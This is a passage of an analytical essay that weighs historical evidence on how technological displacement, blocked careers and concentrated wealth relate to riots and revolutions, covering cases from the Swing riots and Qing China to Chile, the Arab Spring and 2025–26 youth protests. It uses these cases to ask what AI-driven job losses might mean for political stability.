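Crafts has the stronger case. Allen's own later work, based on tables of social classes and their incomes drawn up at the time, puts labour's share at 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846. Capital's share rises in all these estimates, but in Crafts's figures almost all of the gain came out of landowners' share, which fell from 21.8 percent in 1770 to 8.5 percent in 1860. He concludes that economists who want a precedent for AI cutting labour's share must look elsewhere.

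However, what workers could buy may matter more for politics than their share of GDP, and estimates of it vary widely. Charles Feinstein, in an abstract reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s, after allowing for unemployment and the number of dependants each worker supported. Two more recent estimates, which Crafts cites but does not prefer, put the rise in real earnings between 1780 and 1840 at 35 and 46.5 percent.

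Machines may not have been the main cause of the stagnation either. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) attributes it to rapid population growth. Crafts calculates that the same population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries, so even a small rise looks like a good result.

Averages also hide the people who lost most. Cheap machine-spun yarn at first created a boom for handloom weavers, whose numbers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Their weekly pay peaked at 276 pence in 1805 but was back to its 1770 level of 75 pence by 1830. The power loom replaced most of them, and by 1850 only 43,000 were left. Some weavers joined the Luddites, textile workers in the Midlands and the North who smashed machinery from 1811 onwards in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death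 in 1812, the government sent in thousands of troops, and the movement soon collapsed.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The best evidence that machines caused unrest comes from farming. Farm labourers threshed grain by hand, beating it loose from its husks, in the winter, when there was little other work, and earned up to half of their winter income from it. Horse-powered threshing machines made each worker about five times as productive, and water-powered ones about ten times. The threshing machine dates from 1786, but it spread quickly only after 1810, when it became cheaper and more reliable.

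In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot. Within months the unrest spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on officials. Many farmers received threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. Army units eventually restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted.

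Historians had long blamed the riots on a combination of a poor harvest, the loss of common land, strained poor relief, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to isolate the effect of threshing machines. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, usually because a farm with one was for sale or to let, and added the machines listed in official farming surveys. They then matched the machines to riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 13.6 percent of parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent of parishes with at least one.

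This comparison could understate or overstate the machines' effect on riots. Farmers who feared their labourers may have avoided buying machines, or some other feature of a parish may have attracted both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type, which influenced where the machines went but should not have influenced riots in any other way. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soils because heavy clay held water and was hard to work. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil.

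Heavy-soil parishes were otherwise similar to the rest in population density, occupations, spending on the poor and unrest before 1830, but in 1830–32 they had only about half as many riots. With other differences held constant, a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than one entirely on light soil. If soil affected riots only through machines, dividing the difference in riots by the difference in machines gives the effect of one machine, about 6.4 riots. Economists call this method instrumental variables.

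The evidence that threshing machines led to more riots is convincing, but the estimate of 6.4 extra riots per machine is not. Caprettini and Voth's records contain about 600 machines, so that estimate implies roughly 3,800 riots, more than the 3,000 or so that took place. The margin of error is wide, from about 3 to about 10 riots per machine. The newspaper advertisements used to count machines also missed most of them. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but the advertisements show machines in only 36 of those. Because each recorded machine represents several unrecorded ones, the effect of each actual machine must have been much smaller than 6.4 riots. The simple correlation, about 0.35 extra riots per recorded machine, is probably too low for the reasons above.

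Machines were much less strongly associated with riots where people could find other work. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes by distance from 15 manufacturing centres and found that the association was only a third as strong in the nearer half as in the more distant half. Labourers far from a growing town had few alternatives to protest because they couldn't easily leave for work there. The association was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more common land, on which labourers used to graze a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these comparisons suggestive, since they rely on simple correlations because the soil method is too weak when the sample is split in half.

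They also point out that threshing was an unusually harsh case. Farm labourers were the largest group of workers in most English counties, and the machines took away much of their income within about two decades. Women and boys could do the remaining work, so no new skilled jobs appeared. More recent technologies, such as those that replaced telephone operators, affected fewer people more slowly. How closely AI resembles threshing depends on how many people it displaces at once and how close they live to other jobs. Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems must support the people who lose out, because unrest otherwise becomes much more likely.

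### Why the rich gave up part of their power

Before 1832, at most 3 percent of the English population could vote. Many seats in Parliament belonged to "rotten boroughs", decayed places with a handful of voters controlled by a local landowner, while Manchester and Birmingham had no seats. The Great Reform Act of 1832 moved seats to the industrial cities and gave the vote to more property owners. A Parliament full of landowners had to approve it, though they had an obvious interest in refusing.

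*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains such concessions with a model in which a rich minority rules and a poor majority cannot vote. The poor can organise only occasionally, but when they can, they could overthrow the government and take what the rich own, although the fighting would destroy some of it. The rich could tax themselves and hand out the money to prevent this, but the poor know that the payments will stop once the danger has passed, because nothing obliges the rich to continue. Extending the vote solves this problem because the poor majority can then set the tax itself every year.

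A promise of money can be enough to prevent a revolt if dangerous years are common. Let q be the chance that any given year is dangerous, and β the value people place on a payment next year relative to the same payment now. Suppose the rich pay the most they can in every dangerous year and nothing in the others. Starting from a dangerous year, the payments the poor can expect are worth a fraction 1 − β(1 − q) of the transfers they would get by voting for them every year. If β is 0.95 and one year in ten is dangerous, the fraction is about 15 percent, so the promise is worth little and the rich must concede the vote or face a revolt. If nine years in ten are dangerous, the fraction is about 90 percent, so the poor can rely on the payments and the rich keep their power.

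Acemoglu and Robinson's theory implies that a strong, permanently organised workers' movement makes democracy less likely, because workers can then win redistribution without it. They suggest this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state.

The 1832 Act fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model poorly. The electorate grew from about 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent, and the farm labourers who had rioted still could not vote. Acemoglu and Robinson note that extending the vote to only some people does not commit the rich to anything unless the poor become the majority of voters. Parliament seems instead to have given the middle class the vote to keep it from allying with the workers. Earl Grey, then prime minister, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The Acts of 1867 and 1884, which gave the vote to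 many working men, fit the model much better.

### Did the riots change votes?

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether fear of revolution helped to pass the 1832 Reform Act. The timing suited the test because most of the Swing riots came between the general elections of summer 1830 and spring 1831, and the second election was in effect a referendum on reform. Grey's Whigs and a few Radicals supported the bill, and most Tories opposed it. In England the reformers' share of seats rose from 42.9 percent to 56.6 percent.

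Aidt and Franck counted the Swing riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the reformers' success there in 1831 with earlier voting. Each additional riot nearby raised the reformers' share of seats by 0.47 percentage points. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect, which suggests that voters responded to what happened near them. The riots also do not predict the results of the 1826, 1830 or 1835 elections, which they would if rioters had favoured areas that already leaned towards reform.

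Aidt and Franck say that this accounts for about half of the reformers' gain. That seems high, since the average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which at 0.47 points each comes to 4.5 of the 13.7 points, or about a third. Two other methods gave larger effects. When they compared constituencies that had more than one riot with otherwise similar ones that had one or none, the riots accounted for about three-quarters of the gain. When they instead predicted the number of riots in each constituency from its travel time by road from Sevenoaks, the Kent village where the riots started, the effect rose to about 2.5 points per riot. That would imply a gain of 24 points in the average constituency, far more than the reformers achieved. A share between a third and three-quarters seems more plausible.

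The riots seem to have influenced voters more than politicians. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, studied the vote of 22 March 1831, when the House of Commons passed the bill's second reading by 302 to 301. Violence in cities had some influence on members of Parliament, but rural riots had none. Petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more than fear, and some members voted for reform because they or their counties stood to gain. Because the majority was one, any of these influences could have decided the vote. Aidt and Franck also cite Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt, who found that investors demanded a higher return on British government bonds before the Act passed and a lower one straight afterwards, apparently because they thought reform had reduced the danger.

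Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution also preceded democratic reforms in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

### The most concentrated wealth, and no revolution

Alvaredo, Atkinson and Morelli (2018), in *Top wealth shares in the UK over more than a century*, estimate that the richest 1 percent of individuals owned about 70 percent of personal wealth in the two decades before 1914. That was a larger share than in the United States at the time, and more than twice the 32.5 percent that the top 1 percent of American households own now, though the British figure is somewhat higher because it counts individuals instead of households. In Britain, the top 1 percent received about 30 percent of income in 1911, roughly double the estimate for Russia in 1904. Russia had two revolutions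 in 1917, and Great Britain had none. Ireland, then part of the same state, revolted between 1916 and 1921, but over national independence, with religion and land behind it, so the revolt was closer to a conflict over horizontal inequality than to one of the poor against the rich.

Wealth concentration alone, then, is not enough to bring down a government, and several explanations for Britain's stability have some merit.

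Reform is the explanation with the best direct evidence, from the 1831 election and the bond market. It also helps to explain why Britain had no revolution in 1848, when Paris, Vienna and Berlin did. Chartism, Britain's mass movement of the time, had been demanding the vote for all men since 1838. When Parliament rejected its petition in the spring of 1848, tens of thousands of special constables, many of them middle-class men, had turned out to guard London. In several European capitals, the middle class sided with the revolutionaries. The 1832 Act had given much of the British middle class a stake in the existing system, and the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had kept grain prices high for the benefit of landowners, removed another of its grievances. Peter Turchin's colleagues also count mid-century England among the crises that reform defused.

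Rising pay also came at about the right time. By Crafts's figures, real wages grew 17 percent between 1840 and 1850, after growing 16 percent over the previous forty years. Allen and Crafts disagree about the decades before 1840, but both find that wages afterward grew at least as fast as output. Meanwhile, the top 1 percent's share of wealth stayed extremely high. If people judge their lives by how their pay is changing, other people's huge fortunes are easier to tolerate while wages are rising.

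Emigration may have helped too. More than ten million people left the British Isles between 1815 and 1914, most of them for North America and Australia. Evidence from the Swing riots shows that having somewhere to go can replace protest, but it concerns labourers who could walk to a nearby mill town and is far from proving the same for those who could sail to Canada. Policing was clearly effective at ending riots. The army put down the Luddites and the Swing rioters, London had a professional police force from 1829, and every county had one from the late 1850s. Force did not settle the reform crisis of 1831–32, however, because many of the people demanding change were respectable citizens whom the government did not want as enemies.

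Structural-demographic theory, which Goldstone developed for the English Civil War, combines several of these explanations. Urban growth would have raised the popular component of the political stress indicator, but rising relative wages pulled it down after mid-century. Britain's elite had room to grow because industry, the professions and the empire kept creating positions. By the count Crafts cites, the lower middle class rose from 8.6 percent of families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846. The state's finances improved most of all. Turchin and Korotayev measure the state component as public debt relative to GDP, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. British debt was about twice GDP after the Napoleonic Wars and less than a third of GDP by 1914, so even with no change in trust this component would have fallen by more than 80 percent. Victorian governments borrowed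 at low interest rates and always paid their soldiers, whereas Charles I could not pay for one war with Scotland.

This fits the theory well, but it is an explanation after the fact. We can't tell which of these causes was essential from one country that avoided revolution. Reform and higher pay look like the strongest candidates because their timing matches the decline in unrest. Both also depended on something that AI could change.

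### Workers the country could not do without

British workers had bargaining power before 1914 because the economy could not run without them. In 1912 nearly a million coal miners went on strike, and within weeks Parliament passed a law providing for minimum wages in the mines. The richest 1 percent still owned about 70 percent of the wealth, but their factories, railways and ships depended on the miners' coal. Likewise, wages caught up in Allen's second phase because owners had built more factories and needed more people to work in them.

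AI that could replace most workers would weaken both of these. A farm labourer near Manchester could move into a mill, but a displaced clerk or driver would have nowhere to go if AI arrived in every occupation and region at about the same time. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, if the poor can never threaten the rich, the rich neither redistribute income nor share power. Citizens of today's democracies start from a better position because they already have the vote. But Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the rich cannot take the vote back, and that assumption would be less safe in an economy that no longer needed most people.

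The Swing labourers are probably the closest match for workers whom AI might displace, since machines had just removed much of the demand for their labour. Their riots were serious but local, and the army ended them within months. The riots may have delayed further mechanisation. The working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* finds that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The riots also frightened other people into voting for an electoral reform that gave the labourers nothing, and most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884.

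## Blocked careers: China after 1905, Chile in 2019 and graduates now

The Swing labourers were numerous, poor and angry, but the army put them down within months. According to structural-demographic theory, governments have more to fear from elite overproduction, which occurs when there are too few high positions for the people who expected to fill them.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington described the idea before the term existed, arguing in 1968 that many developing countries were producing graduates faster than jobs for them. As Mounk recounts in *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, Huntington thought that frustrated graduates prepare revolutions, frustrated secondary-school leavers plan coups, and frustrated primary-school leavers cause more frequent but less significant unrest. One of his cases was South Korea, where law schools in 1960 produced about 18 times as many graduates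 as the profession could absorb. Student-led protests brought down the country's president that year.

Someone who already knew about South Korea's protests could easily have picked it as an example. Imperial China offers a better test, because the number of careers blocked varied from place to place for reasons unrelated to local politics.

### China's examinations and their abolition

For most of its last 1,300 years, imperial China chose its officials by written examination. Under the Qing dynasty, which ruled from 1644, a candidate first took a licensing examination in the capital of his prefecture, a district between a county and a province in size. If he passed, he was exempt from tax and corporal punishment, and he could earn a living by teaching, managing local affairs or assisting officials. He could then try for the provincial and national degrees that led to government posts.

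About two million men registered for each round of the licensing examination, and about 30,000, or 1.5 percent, passed. Rounds took place twice every three years, and a man could try as often as he liked. If his odds were the same each time, he had a 14 percent chance of passing within ten attempts. Clerks copied out every essay so that examiners could not recognise the handwriting. Historians estimate that 40 to 60 percent of successful candidates had no father or grandfather with a degree, although only a minority of families owned enough land to pay for the years of study.

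For centuries most candidates failed China's imperial examinations, yet the system survived. Research summarised in Broadstreet's *A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism* suggests that the examinations may have helped imperial rule to last. Disappointing many people does not seem to be enough to cause a revolution if they or their sons can try again.

On 2 September 1905 the Empress Dowager Cixi abolished every level of the civil service examinations in a single decree, closing the route they had offered to government office. The government had planned to phase them out over about ten years, but Japan's defeat of Russia that year persuaded the court that China needed modern schools at once. The new route to office favoured people with a foreign education, which few commoners could afford.

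Bai and Jia (2016), in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, noticed that this decree took much more away from some places than from others. The government had fixed the number of men who could pass in each prefecture, for reasons unrelated to revolution. It set the quotas in 1724 and kept them until the 1850s, then revised them once and kept the new numbers from 1873 until the exams ended. County quotas were usually 8, 12, 15 or 20 and did not follow population. A county of 100,000 people and one of 400,000 might both have a quota of 15, which gave people in the smaller county four times the chance of success.

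### Where the revolutionaries came from

Bai and Jia collected the home prefectures of 1,277 people who joined the main revolutionary organisations between 1900 and 1906. They then compared how recruitment changed after 1905 in prefectures with many places per head and in those with few. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, cancels out lasting differences between prefectures and changes that affected the whole country equally, such as anger over a lost war.

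Before September 1905, quotas had no effect on where revolutionaries came from. Afterwards, a prefecture with twice as many places per head as another was 7.7 percentage points more likely to supply at least one revolutionary in a given year. That is a big difference, since only 16 percent of prefectures supplied any in an average year. The estimate adjusts for population, city size, foreign trade and trends within each province.

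To check whether prefectures with generous quotas were simply more rebellious, Bai and Jia looked at the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901, a violent movement against foreigners and Christians whose members were mostly landless peasants. Quotas do not predict where it broke out. The comparison also suggests that China's poor and its would-be officials took part in different revolts.

They also looked for causes of high quotas that should have had no other connection with revolution. One was the number of small rivers in a prefecture. Counties usually formed around rivers, and each county received a quota, so a prefecture with many short rivers had more places than one with a few long ones. The other was a brief burst of examination success before 1425, when officials were about to set the first quotas. Under both methods, higher quotas still raised recruitment, but the estimated effect is two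 to three times as large as the simpler estimate. The river method implies that doubling a prefecture's places per head made it about 26 percentage points more likely to supply a revolutionary. That seems too much when the average was 16 percent, so the simpler estimate is easier to believe.

The explanation that best fits the evidence is that abolition fed revolution because people who had not yet passed the exam lost hope. Hu Hanmin, a revolutionary who later led the Nationalist Party, asked, "who would have followed the revolution if the exam were not abolished?" Abolition might also have revealed that the state was weakening, but tax revenues did not change in a way that would explain the pattern. Existing degree-holders might have rebelled to defend their status, but the number of high degree-holders and officials a prefecture had produced made no difference once Bai and Jia took the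 entry-level quota into account. Students returning from Japan did spread revolutionary ideas, and places that sent more of them produced more revolutionaries, but this was as true before 1905 as after.

In Bai and Jia's model, a commoner joins a revolution if p × λ × (η₁ − η₀) × (w₁ − w₀) is greater than his cost of joining. p is how many others join, and λ is how easily people can coordinate. His chance of entering the elite is η₀ if nothing changes and η₁ after a successful revolution, and w₁ − w₀ is the income gap between the elite and everyone else. Suppose η₁ is 5 percent. If the examinations already give him a 4 percent chance, a successful revolution adds one percentage point. If abolishing them cuts his chance to 1 percent, it adds four points, and his expected gain from joining is four times as large, with the other terms unchanged.

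The formula multiplies everything else by the income gap, which implies that blocked careers are more dangerous in a more unequal society. This would connect wealth concentration directly to the anger of would-be elites, but Bai and Jia had no local figures on inequality, so they could not test it. They did test λ, using the number of dialects in a prefecture as a proxy for how hard it was for people to organise. As the formula predicts, quotas mattered less in prefectures with more dialects.

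Bai and Jia's evidence from before the decree is limited, because the largest revolutionary organisation, the Revolutionary Alliance, was founded only weeks earlier, in August 1905. They found no link between quotas and recruitment in July and August, but two months is a short time in which to detect one. Their lists give the recruits' home districts and little else, so we do not know how many had sat an examination. Among 63 leaders whose education is known, 20 of the 32 with only a traditional schooling joined after 1905, compared with 14 of the 31 with some modern schooling. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the study's findings.

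The evidence is strong that blocked careers helped to fill the revolutionary organisations, but weaker that they brought down the dynasty. In October 1911 soldiers in the city of Wuchang mutinied, uprisings followed in much of the country, and the last emperor abdicated the next February. Prefectures with twice as many exam places per head were about 5 percentage points more likely to have an early uprising, against an average of about 15 percent. However, this compares prefectures at a single moment, with no earlier period as a baseline, and the link is only borderline after accounting for city size and foreign trade.

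### The Qing collapse as a case of political stress

In *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China*, Orlandi, Hoyer, Turchin and colleagues (2023) calculated the political stress indicator (PSI) for 28 decades, covering the whole dynasty. The popular component was the number of people per unit of farmland, the elite component was the number of people per top examination degree, and the state component was the budget deficit relative to revenue.

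Their evidence shows that the national examination became more competitive. In 1691 about 2,500 men sat it and 6.2 percent passed, while in 1850 there were 6,000 candidates and 3.5 percent passed. The government also sold more than 315,000 degrees between 1820 and 1850 to raise money, which added to the number of qualified men it had no posts for. Hong Xiuquan, who had failed the examinations four times, then led the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, in which more than 20 million people died. Most of its other leaders had failed too. The rebellion is probably the best historical example of frustrated aspirants leading the poor. It suggests that instability can depend on both groups, since Hong would have been harmless without a peasant army and peasant unrest might have stayed local without him.

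The statistics are less convincing. Orlandi and colleagues found that the PSI in one decade predicted the number of internal wars in the next, and did so better than droughts, famines or foreign wars. But China's population doubled between 1766 and 1887, while its farmland hardly grew and the number of top degrees changed little by comparison. Population growth therefore roughly doubled both people per unit of farmland and people per degree, and because the index multiplies the two, it rose about fourfold. The index contains no separate information about frustrated candidates, so we can't use it to judge whether they mattered more than hungry farmers.

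The timing is also a problem for the theory. The index peaked in 1840–50, just before the Taiping Rebellion but about sixty years before the dynasty fell, and by 1890 the pass rate had recovered to 5.5 percent. Orlandi and colleagues reply that the relief came too late and that stress never returned to its early level. They may be right, but a theory that allows a sixty-year gap between peak and collapse is hard to disprove.

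### Chile in 2019

Over 25 years, Chile's income per person had doubled and its poverty rate had fallen from 38.6 percent to about 8 percent. Then, in October 2019, school pupils in Santiago protested against a rise in metro fares, and riots spread through the country. There were 3,300 protest actions in three months. The government survived by agreeing to a vote on a new constitution, but voters later rejected both drafts.

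Falling poverty cannot explain Chile's 2019 uprising. Muñoz-Rodríguez, Ferrero and colleagues (2024), in *Squeezed from the top*, attribute it to elite overproduction combined with stagnant relative pay. They built a yearly index of riots, strikes, coups and similar events from 1938 to 2019, using press archives, official documents and books, and compared it with the PSI. The PSI was rising before the 1973 coup, the protests of the early 1980s and the 2019 uprising.

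They also estimated from the data how much each component counted by raising each to a power, an adjustment that Goldstone's original formula lacked. The estimated powers were 0.54 for the state's financial distress, 0.36 for popular pressure and 0.07 for elite competition. Doubling financial distress would therefore raise predicted instability by about 45 percent and doubling popular pressure by 28 percent, but doubling elite competition by only 5 percent. The effect of elite competition is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Leaving it out barely changes the fit, and the simpler version does slightly better on one standard measure that penalises unnecessary complexity.

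This is weak evidence for the conclusion that elite overproduction is one of the main drivers of instability in Chile. Muñoz-Rodríguez and colleagues point out that elite pressure rose before the upheavals of 1973 and 2019, which changed or threatened the political system, and fell before the protests of the 1980s, which did not. The pattern is interesting, but it covers only three events, and the researchers say it is too early to draw a conclusion from it.

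Part of the problem is that their measure of the elite covers only people who have already succeeded, so it leaves out unemployed lawyers, for example. It counts survey respondents whose income is above the average of the top 5 percent, who make up about 1.5 percent of the sample. The paper does describe how a state-backed loan scheme led to a surge of graduates after the mid-2000s, more than the economy could absorb, but its index doesn't include the number of graduates.

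Turchin's formula also has an odd consequence for an economy reshaped by AI. It divides the income left over after workers are paid by the number of people in the elite, and the richer each member is, the lower the elite pressure. Suppose workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent and the size of the elite stays the same. Popular pressure rises by a third, because relative pay has fallen by a quarter. But elite pressure falls by 27 percent, because the same number of people now share 55 percent of income instead of 40. The PSI multiplies the two, so it drops by about 3 percent. On this formula, a large transfer of income from workers to a few owners would barely change the PSI unless it also created more people competing to be owners.

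A single country's history is a weak test. The data cover 82 years but only three big waves of unrest, and averaging the figures over five-year windows makes neighbouring years look alike. Many things besides elite competition rose and fell over the same decades. Political conflict also increased across much of Latin America in the 2010s, so some of the pressure on Chile may have come from abroad. Muñoz-Rodríguez and colleagues say their results do not establish a cause.

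### Schooling without jobs: the Arab Spring

Comparing many countries avoids some of these problems. In December 2010 Mohamed Bouazizi, a Tunisian street vendor, set himself on fire in protest at how local officials had treated him. Within a year, uprisings had removed the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt and Libya. Many people believed a false rumour that Bouazizi was a university graduate, which suggests that Tunisian graduates were discontented.

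Campante and Chor, in *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?*, show that Arab countries educated their young people quickly without creating enough jobs for them. Of the 20 countries where average schooling rose most between 1980 and 2010, eight belonged to the Arab League. Egypt, Tunisia and Yemen combined large gains in schooling with high unemployment, and all three had major uprisings. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had both the schooling and the jobs, and neither had a major uprising.

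Anger is only part of their explanation. The skills people learn at school are useful both at work and in politics, and time spent organising a demonstration is time not spent earning. Educated people therefore give up less income by protesting when employers don't pay well for their skills. This explains why the educated react more strongly to a bad labour market, without assuming that they are angrier than the poor.

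Campante and Chor tested the idea with a survey from 2005–07 that asked people in 40 countries whether they had attended a lawful demonstration or might do so. Among people with at least some secondary education, willingness to demonstrate was higher in countries where schooling had risen quickly, but only if unemployment was also high. Voting, which takes little effort, showed no such clear pattern. In a companion paper, *The People Want the Fall of the Regime*, Campante and Chor also compared individuals and found that rising education together with disappointing economic results helps to explain who protests.

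They also found that, between 1990 and 2009, countries were more likely to change their leader within a five-year period when schooling was rising and unemployment was high. An extra six percentage points of unemployment was associated with a 36 percent higher probability of a change. About 70 percent of that increase came from unemployment alone and 30 percent from its combination with rising schooling, so general joblessness mattered more than blocked graduates did.

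These figures count an election defeat the same way as a revolution, so they are weak evidence about revolts, but they do give a clue to what prevents them. Outside the Middle East, 19 countries had the same mixture of more schooling and few jobs, and 13 of them changed leaders between 2005 and 2009. Of eight such countries in the Middle East, only Iran and Iraq did. The countries outside the region were mostly democracies, where voters could remove a government peacefully.

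The exception was Kazakhstan, which had the schooling, the unemployment and no real elections. In their paper on the Arab Spring, Campante and Chor wrote that they would not be shocked to see instability there. In January 2022 protests over fuel prices turned into riots that killed more than 200 people, though the president stayed in power with the help of Russian-led troops. One good guess does not validate the theory, and Campante and Chor say more work is needed to show cause and effect.

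### The youth protests of 2025 and 2026

Young people have since brought down more governments. In September 2025 Nepal banned 26 social media platforms. Within days protesters had set fire to government buildings and politicians' homes, and Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned. At least 76 people died. The following month in Madagascar, an army unit sided with crowds who had been protesting for weeks over electricity and water cuts, and President Andry Rajoelina lost power.

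Lichtenberg (2026), in *42% of America's recent college grads are working jobs that don't need a degree*, connects protests like Nepal's with Turchin's theory. Youth unemployment in Nepal was about 21 percent, and before the social media ban people shared posts about "Nepo Kids", the children of politicians who showed off their luxuries online. The protesters resented inequality, but they objected to wealth gained through political connections rather than to wealth itself.

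India's protests fit the theory best. In May 2026 the country's chief justice compared some activists and unemployed young people to cockroaches, and later said this had referred to people with fraudulent degrees. Abhijeet Dipke, a 30-year-old graduate of Boston University, responded by creating the Cockroach Janta Party, a parody of the governing party that grew into a protest movement. The movement mainly protested against leaks of questions from national examinations, including the one that selects medical students. The education minister resigned in July, but the government survived. In France, school pupils have been walking out since September 2026 over teacher shortages, crowded classes and Parcoursup, the national system for allocating university places.

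Bangladesh in 2024 resembles China in 1905 even more closely. Students protested against a rule that reserved 30 percent of government jobs for the families of veterans of the 1971 war of independence. After the police killed hundreds of protesters, the movement turned against the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, who fled the country.

Protesters in India and Bangladesh demanded access to careers. The link to graduate underemployment is much looser in Nepal and Madagascar, where it rests on general youth unemployment and slogans. A jobless rate of 21 percent is weak evidence by itself, because Mounk reports about the same rate for young people in China, where no government has fallen. Madagascar's protesters wanted water and electricity, a demand that reflects ordinary hardship more than blocked careers.

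None of these governments fell because of AI, but they show how quickly a youth movement can grow once it has a target, and how much the outcome depends on whether soldiers and police obey. Goldstone's account of 1789 and the Russian case of 1917 point to the same thing.

### What has happened to graduate jobs

In rich countries, AI is most likely to frustrate new graduates. Lichtenberg reports that, by the New York Federal Reserve's measure, about 42 percent of American graduates aged 22 to 27 were underemployed in June 2026, meaning that they worked in jobs that do not usually require a degree. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the rate was slightly higher in November 2025, at 42.4 percent, and higher still in October 2020, at 43.4 percent.

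Unemployment has changed more. The rate for recent graduates was 5.7 percent in June, against 4.1 percent for all workers. Recent graduates were more likely to be unemployed than the average worker in only eight months from 1990 to 2018, but they have been in every month since January 2021. This change began almost two years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so AI cannot have started it.

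The pattern by subject is also mixed. Graduates in computer engineering and computer science, whose work AI does well, had unemployment rates of 7.8 and 7 percent in 2024. AI could be a cause, but technology companies were also cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Underemployment was highest among graduates in criminal justice and the performing arts, where AI is an unlikely cause.

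The best evidence that AI is affecting young workers' jobs comes from payroll records. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent since late 2022, relative to workers of the same age in less exposed occupations. Older workers in the exposed occupations showed no such decline. A year later the gap was still growing.

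Peter McCrory, head of economics at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sees no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. He found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers, and he doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably in the next year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, contrasts his analysis with the warnings of Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years.

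Both findings can be right. American statistics classify unemployed people by the last job they held, so a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but has never had a job isn't counted as an unemployed programmer. If companies are keeping their staff and hiring fewer beginners, McCrory's comparison would miss much of the damage, while payroll records of 22-year-olds would show it. His result is good evidence that AI has not caused mass unemployment, but much weaker evidence that careers are as easy to start as they were.

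### Is there a surplus elite?

Mounk thinks the idea of a surplus elite, as applied to America, rests on a confusion. Turchin sometimes uses "elite" broadly, for people with high incomes or degrees, and sometimes narrowly, for people in rare positions of honour or power, such as elected office.

Mounk argues that America has no surplus of elites if "elite" is defined broadly. By his figures, from 2024, households headed by someone with a bachelor's degree had a median income of $117,600, against $80,610 for all households. Underemployment among young graduates was no higher than three decades earlier. He accepts that there is a surplus under a narrow definition, but says there always was, because more people have always wanted to be famous writers or professors than could be. In America, he argues, those who fail generally find decent work. He adds that the voters behind Donald Trump's rise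 were mostly working-class people fed up with the elite, not people who had failed to join it.

His complaint about definitions is hard to answer. The Qing study measures the elite by top degrees, the Chilean study by high incomes, and commentary on American graduates by whether a job needs a diploma. These groups would not behave alike, and a researcher who can choose among them will find elite overproduction almost anywhere. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026), a review of 127 works in Turchin's field, likewise found that researchers apply structural-demographic theory more often than they test it.

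His argument about incomes is weaker. The income of the typical household headed by a graduate reflects the pay of people who started work in the 1990s, which is a poor guide to the prospects of someone who graduates in 2026. A movement can also have working-class voters and frustrated leaders, as the Taiping Rebellion had peasant soldiers and leaders who had failed their examinations. But nearly every movement has some educated leaders with a disappointment in their past, so finding them afterwards is weak evidence. Bai and Jia's study is stronger evidence than the others because they measured blocked careers before the revolt, using quotas that nobody had chosen for that purpose.

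The way careers are blocked also matters. China's 1905 decree removed the existing way up, whereas South Korea produced a surplus of graduates slowly by expanding universities while the number of good jobs stayed the same. AI that takes over the work of junior lawyers, analysts and programmers would be more like the decree, because it would close the usual way into a career for people who had already paid for the training. The effect would probably be less complete than in Qing China, which had one main route to advancement. A graduate today can move to another occupation, at least until AI reaches that one too, and in a democracy she can vote against the government. The Qing replaced the old route with a foreign education that only the well-off could afford. If companies stop training beginners and the remaining openings go to people whose parents can support them or introduce them, graduates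 may come to resent the advantages of family money and connections, as Nepal's protesters did.

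## The United States and the forecast of a violent 2020s

Most tests of structural-demographic theory concern upheavals that the researchers already knew about. The best-known exception is a short letter in Nature from February 2010, in which Peter Turchin forecast "a period of growing instability in the United States and western Europe" over the next ten years. Riots had been rare in both for decades. In 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, protests and riots spread across the United States. The forecast is relevant to AI because its formula starts from the relative wage, which AI would lower if it moved income from workers to owners.

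### Two centuries of American violence

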